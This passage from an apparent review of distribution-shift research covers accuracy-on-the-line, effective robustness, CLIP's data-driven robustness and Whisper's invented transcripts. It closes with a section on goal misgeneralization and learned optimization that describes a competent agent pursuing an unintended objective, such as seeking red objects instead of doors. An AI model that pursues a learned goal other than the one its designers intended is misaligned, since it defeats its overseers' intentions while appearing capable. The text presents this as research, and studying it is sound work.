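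Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16% to 42%. Further training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models on generated images from some of the cases, then tested them on original images from other cases, whose spurious features had not appeared in the extra training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced this loss to about 7 points, but also lowered the score on the spurious cases to 64.8%.

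Yang and colleagues take the loss as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for part of their usual performance. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut during the training. The prominent feature in the generated images always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could have learned to avoid whichever answer the most prominent feature suggested.

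## Accuracy on the line

For many distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on data like its training data closely predicts its accuracy on the shifted data. When researchers plot one accuracy against the other for hundreds of models, the points fall near a single line.

### From two scatter plots to thousands of models

The pattern first appeared when Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on ImageNetV2. The models' ranking barely changed, and a simple formula summarised the results:

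accuracy on new images = 1.11 × accuracy on original images − 20.2 points.

For a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69 and the constant was −72.7 points.

Such formulas can't hold at every accuracy. The one for CIFAR-10 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that gets fewer than 43% of the original images right. Recht and colleagues found a better fit after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point matters more. Improving from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while improving from 50% to 51% hardly reduces them. The logit transform, log(a/(1 − a)) for an accuracy a, has a similar effect.

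The table compares the formula above with a probit line. The line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues later fitted to 50 ImageNet models in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022).

| Model | Original images | New images | Predicted by straight line | Predicted by probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
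| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

The straight line and the probit line nearly coincide for accurate models. For Fisher vectors, a method from before modern neural networks, the straight line is 5 points too low and the probit line is within 1 point.

Miller and colleagues then tested how far the pattern extends by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, and evaluating them on many shifts. The table gives the R² of each line, which is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for on the probit scale.

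| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 to foggy CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images (FMoW), later years and worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

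Most choices that developers make move a model along the line, not off it. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied models' size, regularization and optimizer, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on as little as 1% of the images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. A large network whose training is stopped early and a small one trained to the end will therefore tend to have the same OOD accuracy if their in-distribution accuracy is the same. Taori and colleagues found something similar on ImageNetV2. Training on a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, or on only some of its classes, changed models' accuracy but not their position relative to the line.

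Training on data from another source sometimes moves models off the line. Pretraining on ImageNet left models that classify satellite images on their original line but put models that classify camera-trap images on a new one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet teaches a network to recognise objects from many viewpoints. This helps with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. CLIP is the best-known outlier of this kind.

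### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, Taori and colleagues' measure of robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, has a simple formula:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the acc₂ that the line predicts from acc₁. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 ImageNet models that had no special training for robustness.

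Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.45 on the probit scale. An in-distribution accuracy of 76% has a probit value of 0.71. Subtracting 0.45 gives 0.26, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 60% on the shifted data. If a model with 76% in-distribution accuracy gets 75% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 15 points. The same line predicts 80% for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy and 95% for one with 98%, so the expected drop in accuracy shrinks as models improve.

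A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. Suppose a ten-class model has 90% accuracy on the original test set and 80% on the shifted one, which puts it exactly on this line. If it guesses at random on half of its inputs, its accuracies fall to 50% and 45%. The line predicts 33% shifted accuracy for a model with 50% original accuracy, so the damaged model has 12 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues describe this as an easy way to leave the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes. In this example, the change is −35 points.

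The two measures also gave conflicting results for the adversarially trained models that Taori and colleagues tested on video frames. On one set of frames, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

### Why a line might arise

Recht and colleagues offered a simple account, only as an illustration, in which a model's chance of classifying an image correctly depends on the gap between the model's skill and the image's difficulty. If difficulty is normally distributed in each test set, the probit accuracies of all models fall exactly on a line. The line's intercept depends on how much harder the new images are, and its slope depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set. The account assumes that a more skilled model has a better chance on every image.

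Miller and colleagues instead started with a model of the data. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread σ. A linear classifier measures each point along one direction. If each centre lies at a distance m from the classifier's boundary in that direction, the accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The probit transform undoes Φ, so the probit accuracy is m/σ.

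The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so the push has little effect on m. For every linear classifier trained without knowledge of the push, this gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift).

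The possible error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. If the shift leaves the centres 70% as far apart as before and doesn't change the spread, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 82%, and one with 76% accuracy falls to 69%.

This account also predicts that the line will break if an adversary chooses the push after seeing the models, if pretraining data contain information about the push, or if the clouds change shape. Miller and colleagues tested the last case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the images. This is good evidence that the shape of the data matters, but the account does not explain everything. For instance, it predicts a line with no intercept, while the fitted line for ImageNetV2 has an intercept of about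 −0.3.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

A developer who knows the line for a new setting can use it to predict a model's accuracy there, but fitting the line requires labels from that setting. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without those labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data. When the networks' accuracies lay close to a line, their rates of agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

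This suggests a simple method of estimating accuracy:

1. Measure how often pairs of networks agree on familiar data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
2. Convert the rates to the probit scale and fit a line to them.
3. If the fit is close, apply the same slope and intercept to a model's accuracy on familiar data.

On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 76% in-distribution accuracy, it predicts 66% accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the line fitted with labels predicts 64%. On datasets where the relation held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by at most 2 points on average. A poor linear fit for agreement is also a warning that the fit for accuracy may be poor. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from different hospitals, R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy.

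Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. Two networks can agree because both are right or because they make the same mistake. The match did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests. *ODP Bench* (2025) evaluated label-free estimators, including one based on agreement. Most ranked models well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

Agreement also can't expose a mistake that all the models share. If every delivery robot had learned to go to the lift, the method would predict no loss of accuracy in the second building.

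### Shifts without a rising line

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, OOD accuracy became more variable.

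Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained another 24,000 with a method that penalises classifiers for responding to the same features, which produced a wider range of behaviour. They found a pattern in the scatter when they compared classifiers built on the same network. For many of the networks, accuracy on data from the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

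The choice of models can hide the falling trend. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band instead, because classifiers differed more between networks than within each one. Earlier studies had mostly compared different architectures at the end of training, so they could have missed similar trends.

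The inverse pattern appeared to some degree on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, which shows birds on swapped backgrounds. Teney and colleagues also proved that the pattern can arise in a linear model, where adding a spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data but raises it on new data if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. Teney and colleagues suggest that mild shifts produce rising lines, larger ones produce scatter or falling lines, and the most severe leave every model with low OOD accuracy. This ordering is informal, and they could not say how common inverse correlations are.

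None of this contradicts the linear trends for ImageNetV2 or satellite images. Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception and said that researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy. But the result does affect how researchers should choose models. If they keep only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy, they discard any that are less accurate in distribution but more accurate elsewhere, and so can't discover that this trade-off exists.

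*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced another inverse pattern to noisy labels. To fit a wrong label, a network has to rely on irrelevant details of that training example. This may reduce its accuracy only slightly on familiar data but can cause many errors when the irrelevant details shift. More training data did not necessarily solve the problem.

### Groups of images on which better models do worse

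Models with higher accuracy on the original distribution can also do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on part of it. In this invented example, three models answer ten questions from a new setting.

| | Accuracy on familiar data | Right on six of the questions | Right on the other four | Right on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 80% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
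| Model C | 90% | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Model C is best overall and worst on the group of four. Salaudeen and colleagues built an algorithm, OODSelect, that searches for such groups in real benchmarks. It starts with up to 4,200 models trained on the same data and a record of which test examples each model gets right. The developer fixes the group's size, S. The algorithm looks for the S examples that give the lowest correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the group, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

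Trying every possible group would take too long, so OODSelect gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation(in-distribution accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight near S, and λ sets its strength. In practice most weights end up close to 0 or 1. The table shows the largest groups that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

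| Test set | Examples | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from a new photo collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (a new camera trap) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

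On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the group of 55,000 images. The positive trend must therefore come largely from the remaining quarter, where better models are much more accurate.

An algorithm that searches through thousands of examples for a negative correlation may well find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues took several precautions against this:

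- **Separate models.** They chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on another. A coincidence among the first set would not usually recur in the second.
- **Different architectures.** They repeated the test with unrelated families of networks in the two sets. The correlation changed in strength, but the conclusions held.
- **Random groups.** Groups of the same size drawn at random kept the strong positive correlation of the full set.
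- **Hard examples.** The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply collecting difficult or mislabelled images.
- **Rank correlation.** A measure that depends only on the models' order gave similar results, so a few extreme models were not responsible.

These checks make it likely that the pattern really reflects how such models treat these images. The pattern also conflicts with the skill-and-difficulty account, in which a better model has a better chance of getting each image right. However, Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images, and they did not show that someone could recognise in advance which new X-rays belong to the group.

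It is also unclear what the images in a group have in common. In the chest X-rays, a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the group and 61% of the full set, a modest difference. Descriptions generated by language models were inconsistent. Spurious features are a plausible cause, but the experiment does not identify them. Differences in how hospitals label the same image could have a similar effect, because a model that learned the first hospital's conventions more exactly would make more errors when judged by the second's.

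Vision-language models not trained specifically on these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected groups, including 0.94 for the X-rays. This fits the idea that the other models had learned something misleading from the familiar data. However, Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust. It may be that neither part of the data was in-distribution for them in the usual sense, or that they had seen all of it in training.

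### Whether benchmarks on the line test the right thing

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose that most of the benchmarks don't change spurious features in a harmful way, so removing those features brings no advantage. This would explain results like DomainBed's, where ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. Another reading of those results is that spurious features seldom matter in practice.

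According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the new data. The coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimization (IRM) meet this condition because colour's relation to the label reversed in the test. If colour had remained a better guide than shape, a model that used colour would have beaten one that used shape on both the original and the new data, and the two models would have fallen on a rising line.

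Salaudeen and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a shift can reliably reveal dependence on spurious features, in-distribution and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. A benchmark with such a correlation is therefore "misspecified" for detecting that dependence. They find that most of the leading benchmarks they examined are misspecified in this way.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If a second hospital's images also show tubes in most patients with the condition, the model will score well there. But it may still miss patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

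The researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks that are not on the line and examining each dataset's results separately instead of averaging them. The 2026 conference abstract also suggests building new tests from events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

A benchmark that is misspecified for studying spurious features may still be a fair test of how a model will perform, if real deployments resemble it. A benchmark whose results don't fall on a line is not necessarily a good test either. Noisy labels or a test set with few independent examples can also scatter the results, so Camelyon17's scatter does not by itself show that spurious features are responsible.

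Results on a more demanding test support the central claim. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports experiments on three text datasets, with three ways of creating a misleading shortcut in each. The shortcuts reversed in the new data. In all nine cases, ordinary training had higher in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and IRM had higher OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. IRM had shown no such benefit on DomainBed. The researchers built the reversals into their data, so the experiments do not measure how often shortcuts reverse in actual use.

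## Pretraining data as the main source of robustness

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. Its OOD accuracy was well above what its in-distribution accuracy would predict, based on the trend that most other models follow. It did far better than earlier models on shifted test sets where years of work on training methods had achieved little.

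CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. It trains on batches of captioned images, learning to make each image's numbers more similar to its own caption's than to the other captions'. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text whose numbers are most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.

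OpenAI's post introducing CLIP compares the model with a ResNet-101 that was trained on ImageNet's labels and matches CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
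| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled ResNet-50) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

ResNet-101's score on ImageNetV2 falls on the probit line for that test set. CLIP scores 5.8 points above the line, which is its effective robustness. CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 is much larger on the other test sets, although ImageNet-A exaggerates it because the photographs were selected using a network very similar to ResNet-101.

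The comparison also depends on using ImageNet as the reference. Unlike CLIP, ResNet-101 had the advantage of being trained on ImageNet, so its 76.2% is an in-distribution score. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a study that added YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, as a second reference. Measured against both, none of the models was significantly more robust than the others. CLIP still makes far fewer errors on drawings and odd viewpoints, which is what matters to a user, but its effective robustness is weak evidence of a general ability to handle new data.

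### The search for the cause

CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of language in training, the text prompts, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with their text. They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that changing it moves models along the line, not off it.

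To isolate the effect of language, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) used images with both class labels and captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and the paper recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text contained the class name for 94% of these images. The paper then compared a CLIP model trained on the images and text with an ordinary classifier trained on the same images and their labels. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

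In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models. They first trained a network on the photographs alone, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave them labels for about 1.7 million photographs, and trained the network to predict those labels. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions.

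Prompts and the contrastive loss had little effect on robustness. In more than a hundred tests, some prompts increased effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive methods stayed close to the ImageNet line.

The remaining explanation was the source of the images. On this account, captions helped indirectly, by allowing OpenAI to use a very varied set of images without paying people to label them.

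The experiments are good evidence against language as the main cause, but weaker evidence about which properties of the images help, because "the training distribution" covers style, subject, viewpoint and much else. The models also had only about half the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's best model. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points to an apparent counterexample, a study in which models trained with captions did better than models trained on images alone when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive. But that study measured how well the models transferred to new tasks, so both results may be right.

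### Which data, and how much

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether variety in itself makes models robust, in which case training on two sources should work better than training on either alone. They used six public collections of captioned images, each with between 5 and 15 million examples. No collection was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock stock photographs did best on sketches, and models trained on pictures from Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the source made almost no difference.

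They then mixed YFCC-15M with web images from the public LAION dataset. Models trained on 7.5 million examples from each source fell between the YFCC and LAION lines. Training on all 30 million examples produced the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly between the two. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that adding a worse source dilutes the robustness that a better one provides. The larger mixture may still be better for a developer, since more data usually moves a model up its line.

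These studies tested CLIP models zero-shot, but developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on their own task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on many different image datasets, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 camera-trap photographs from iWildCam, and tested them on photographs from new cameras.

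| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Lower, but 25,000 images still helped a lot; 5,000 hardly helped |
| 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower |
| Only 5 very broad classes | Lower, but better than no pretraining |
| Only objects, or only animals | About the same for both |
| Fewer subclasses within each class | No change |
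| Fractal patterns instead of photographs | Much lower, but better than no pretraining |
| AI-generated pictures instead of photographs | Same with 150,000 images, slightly lower with a million |

Quantity mattered most here, and diversity hardly at all. The apparent conflict with the finding about CLIP arises because the two studies varied different things. Ramanujan and colleagues changed how many kinds of dog or bird the network saw, for example, which does not add drawings or new viewpoints. The task matters as well. Images from new camera traps are, like the earlier ones, photographs of animals, so a network may need only general visual features, which it can learn from pictures of furniture.

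Beyond some point, more pretraining data also stopped improving robustness. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, OpenAI's CLIP models fell on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as networks pretrained on ImageNet, although CLIP had learned from about 300 times as many images.

### What fine-tuning loses

Fine-tuning can remove much of the robustness that pretraining provides. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Anders Andreassen and others, which found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. The usual remedy is WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and others introduced in 2021. It averages each weight of the original network, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

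θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between usually give networks that work well, because the fine-tuned model started from the original's weights. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one.

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning a small CLIP model on ImageNet. TPGM, the last method in this table, limits how far each layer can move from its original weights.

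| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 63.4% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 68.8% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 63.8% | 43.3% | 60.9% | 22.5% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 61.1% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 32.6% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 64.8% | 32.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 11.5 points, but lowered it by 8 points on ImageNet-R and by 10 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose, but effective robustness there fell from 6 points to 1. The original CLIP, with 63.4% on ImageNet, scored 6 points above the 50.5% that the line predicts for ImageNetV2, while the fine-tuned model scored 1 point above its predicted 62.7%.

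WiSE-FT recovered nearly all of the loss on ImageNet-A but only about a third of the loss on ImageNet-R, and it kept 3.4 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. However, it lost 4.7 of the 11.5 points gained on ImageNet. TPGM looks better in this comparison because it kept almost all of the ImageNet gain and was close to or ahead of WiSE-FT on every shifted set, though a different α might change that ranking.

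Chopra and colleagues also proposed their own method, GRACE, which is meant to resist adversarial attacks as well. It classified 25.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, while the four versions in the table got none right. But its accuracy was 58.5% on ImageNet-R and 20.0% on ImageNet-A, both lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### How much was already in the training data

CLIP may score well simply because its training data included the kinds of images in the test. ImageNet contains very few sketches, for example, but the web, where CLIP's training images came from, has many.

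OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers studying this question train their own versions on LAION. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of the sketches least similar to its training data.

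To test whether look-alikes explained the results, they dropped every training image that was more similar to some test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the web data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is, by this measure. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Look-alikes therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

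But removing a sketch of a dog that resembles a test image leaves millions of other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the remaining images. They kept only images that the classifiers could sort with 98% precision, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 study's most thorough pruning were renditions.

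They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

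Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. On most of the individual rendition test sets, the model trained on photographs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of images, and this ratio was stable for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

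That is fair for drawings, but the results for photographs were different. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on all kinds of images. Something in web photographs seems to help with new photographs, and it could again be familiarity. The web also has plenty of pictures of chairs lying on their sides, for example, but nobody has removed those from the training data to test this. Doing so would be hard because, according to the 2023 study, it's unclear what distinguishes the images in a set like ImageNet-A from other photographs.

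Some learning also transferred between styles. Models that had trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A small amount of data from a new setting may therefore be more useful when the model has already trained extensively on a related one.

### Pretraining without robustness, and the role of architecture

Pretraining on a very large dataset does not guarantee robustness. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. These models learn from huge collections of tables, many of them artificial. A user gives the model some labelled rows, and it predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

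The tests involved predicting voter turnout in the American South using data from other regions, lead exposure in children using data from households at a different poverty level, and loan repayment after the share of people who repay had changed. AUROC generally fell under shift, by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that did better on in-distribution data also tended to do better on shifted data, and none was consistently more robust than would be expected from its in-distribution score.

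Loza and colleagues also compared kinds of pretraining data. Average losses were 0.019 for models they class as pretrained on real tables and 0.012 for those pretrained on artificial ones. This comparison is weak because it covers only three datasets and because the paper classes one model, TabFM, as pretrained on real tables while describing its training tables as artificial. But the main result fits the evidence from images. A vast collection of other tables may contain little about how voting in the South differs from voting elsewhere.

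There is less evidence that architecture matters. OpenAI found that the size and architecture of its CLIP models did not affect their robustness. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from replacing CLIP's usual transformer networks with Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence and keeps a running summary. After training on the same 12 million captioned images, the better Mamba model averaged 35.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer.

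Almost all of this gain may come from one test. On ImageNet-O, another set of images selected for their difficulty, a Mamba model scored 49.8% and the best transformer 40.1%. On the other four sets, the two models both averaged about 31.5%. The study also reports raw accuracy, not effective robustness, and Mamba models were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet. The ImageNet-O result is still notable because the Mamba model beat a transformer trained on 167 times as much data.

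### The speech experiment of 2016, revisited

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed a speech experiment that would vary the test recordings but keep a standard training set. OpenAI later changed the training data instead, training its recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. The table shows word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words.

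| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Volunteers reading sentences aloud (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of all 13 sets other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

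The two systems appear equally accurate on clean audiobooks, but Whisper makes less than half as many errors elsewhere. With pub noise added to LibriSpeech recordings, several other models beat Whisper when the noise was faint but did worse when it was loud. As with CLIP and drawings, much of this speech probably resembled Whisper's training data, since the internet has plenty of accents and bad microphones, though that hardly matters to someone who needs a transcript.

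The other half of the 2016 proposal, a system that can detect when it is failing, proved harder. Whisper produces text much as a language model does, predicting each word from the audio and the words before it. When the audio contains little speech, the output can still be a fluent sentence, with no sign in the transcript that it is doubtful. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's estimate of whether a segment contained any speech was not enough to identify silence, so they combined it with the average probability of the words.

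Whisper continued to invent text after its release. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used the model to transcribe interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, so people with aphasia, who tend to pause more, were at greater risk. A problem this rare barely changes the average word error rate.

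In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the model on city sounds that contained no speech. They traced over 75% of the inventions to three of the 20 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input influence each word. Retraining those three on recordings without speech removed more than 80% of the inventions and barely changed accuracy on LibriSpeech. Again, someone had to discover the failure before it could be fixed by adding the kind of data that the model had handled badly.

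Training on many distributions has worked better than any specialised method for ignoring spurious features, but it still has the limits that Amodei and colleagues foresaw. Now that training sets include a large part of the web, it has become difficult to test models on data very different from what they were trained on. Researchers have had to retrain models on data with a whole style removed, or invent new distortions, as in LAION-C. Developers also still need a way to recognise inputs that the training data did not cover. Whisper's invented sentences show that a model can lack one even after training on 680,000 hours of varied speech.

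## Goal misgeneralization is named and demonstrated

Most of the research described so far measures how much competence a system loses on new data. In 2019 a group of AI safety researchers described a different failure, in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, like the delivery robot that stacks its parcels neatly beside the lift.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) mainly discusses networks that learn to search, which means they compare possible plans and pick the one that scores best by some internal objective. The designers do not write this objective. Training adjusts the network until it gets good results on the training data, so the network can learn any objective that produces those results, even one that does badly on other data.

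Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for either doors or red things, and it would score equally well either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would still navigate skilfully, but it would go to a red object instead of a door.

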